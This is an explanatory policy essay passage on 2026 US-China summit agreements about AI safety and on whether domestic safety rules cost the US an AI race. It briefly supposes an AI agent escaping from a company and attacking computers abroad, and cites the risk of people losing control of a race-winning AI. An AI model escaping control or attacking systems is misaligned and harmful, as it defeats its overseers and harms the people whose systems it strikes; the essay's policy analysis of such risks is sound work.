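The United States and China discussed AI at two summits in autumn 2026. When Xi Jinping visited the White House on 24 September, he urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

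Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on minimum guardrails and said the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports just before the meeting. A day later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

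That agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). More than a week after the summit, neither side had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). An earlier agreement was narrower but firmer. In November 2024, the White House published a statement that Xi and President Biden had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

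If an AI agent escaped from a company in one country and attacked computers in the other, a channel for communicating about incidents might keep the victim from mistaking the accident for an act of war. But it would not oblige anyone to prevent such accidents, and no measure announced so far sets a level of safety that developers in both countries must reach.

### Do domestic rules lose the race?

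Many American politicians, several of whom Arbel and Tokson quote, argue that safety rules would let China win. Vice President Vance warned that if America paused, its people could be "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Senator Ted Cruz said that America should beat China by out-innovating it, not by burdening developers with European rules. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote of military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Democrats have made part of the argument too. Senator Chuck Schumer warned that falling behind on AI would mean falling behind everywhere.

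This concern is reasonable if a lead in AI brings lasting power. Amodei compares a country three years behind to an army of medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. So people who worry about safety can also want their own country to lead. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, told Congress that AI built under authoritarian governments would carry those governments' values, and that the United States had to win but also deal with the technology's risks.

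Arbel and Tokson reply that the race is largely an illusion. AI has no finish line, unlike the space race, which ended when somebody reached the Moon. Discoveries spread through publications, open weights, distillation and staff who change jobs, so a country that speeds up helps its rivals speed up too. Customers switch easily between models, which makes a commercial lead hard to keep. Calling the contest a race helps create one, because each country treats the other's investment as a threat. It also gives companies an excuse to neglect safety.

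They accept that some technologies, such as stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, have produced leads that lasted for decades. Those leads depended on factories and practical skills that are hard to copy. They also accept that AI able to improve itself could produce a lasting lead, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow it down. They made this argument in May 2026. Later evidence that AI development has sped up sharply at OpenAI and Anthropic weakens this part of their case, though it does not prove that the leader would gain a lasting lead.

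Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take the possibility of a decisive lead more seriously but still oppose racing. They warn that the United States might lose the race, that the race might start a war, or that people might lose control of the AI that wins it. They do not think China is yet committed to racing to superintelligence, and they fear that an American sprint could change that. If they are right, the model overstates how hard the foreign team in the worked case is trying to win. But Chinese companies still compete with American ones and with each other, whatever their government intends.

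The claim that knowledge spreads quickly supports both sides. If it does, slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones somewhat, which reduces the downside of a floor. But the American lead would also stay short, which limits how much delay a floor can impose.

The race argument is therefore weak against most of the rules now in force, which place little burden on a leading developer. It is stronger against a review that takes most of a year, or a speed rule that binds only American companies. Even then, it matters what the country would do with the lead. A developer that skips seven months of safety work to keep a seven-month lead gains no safety from being ahead.
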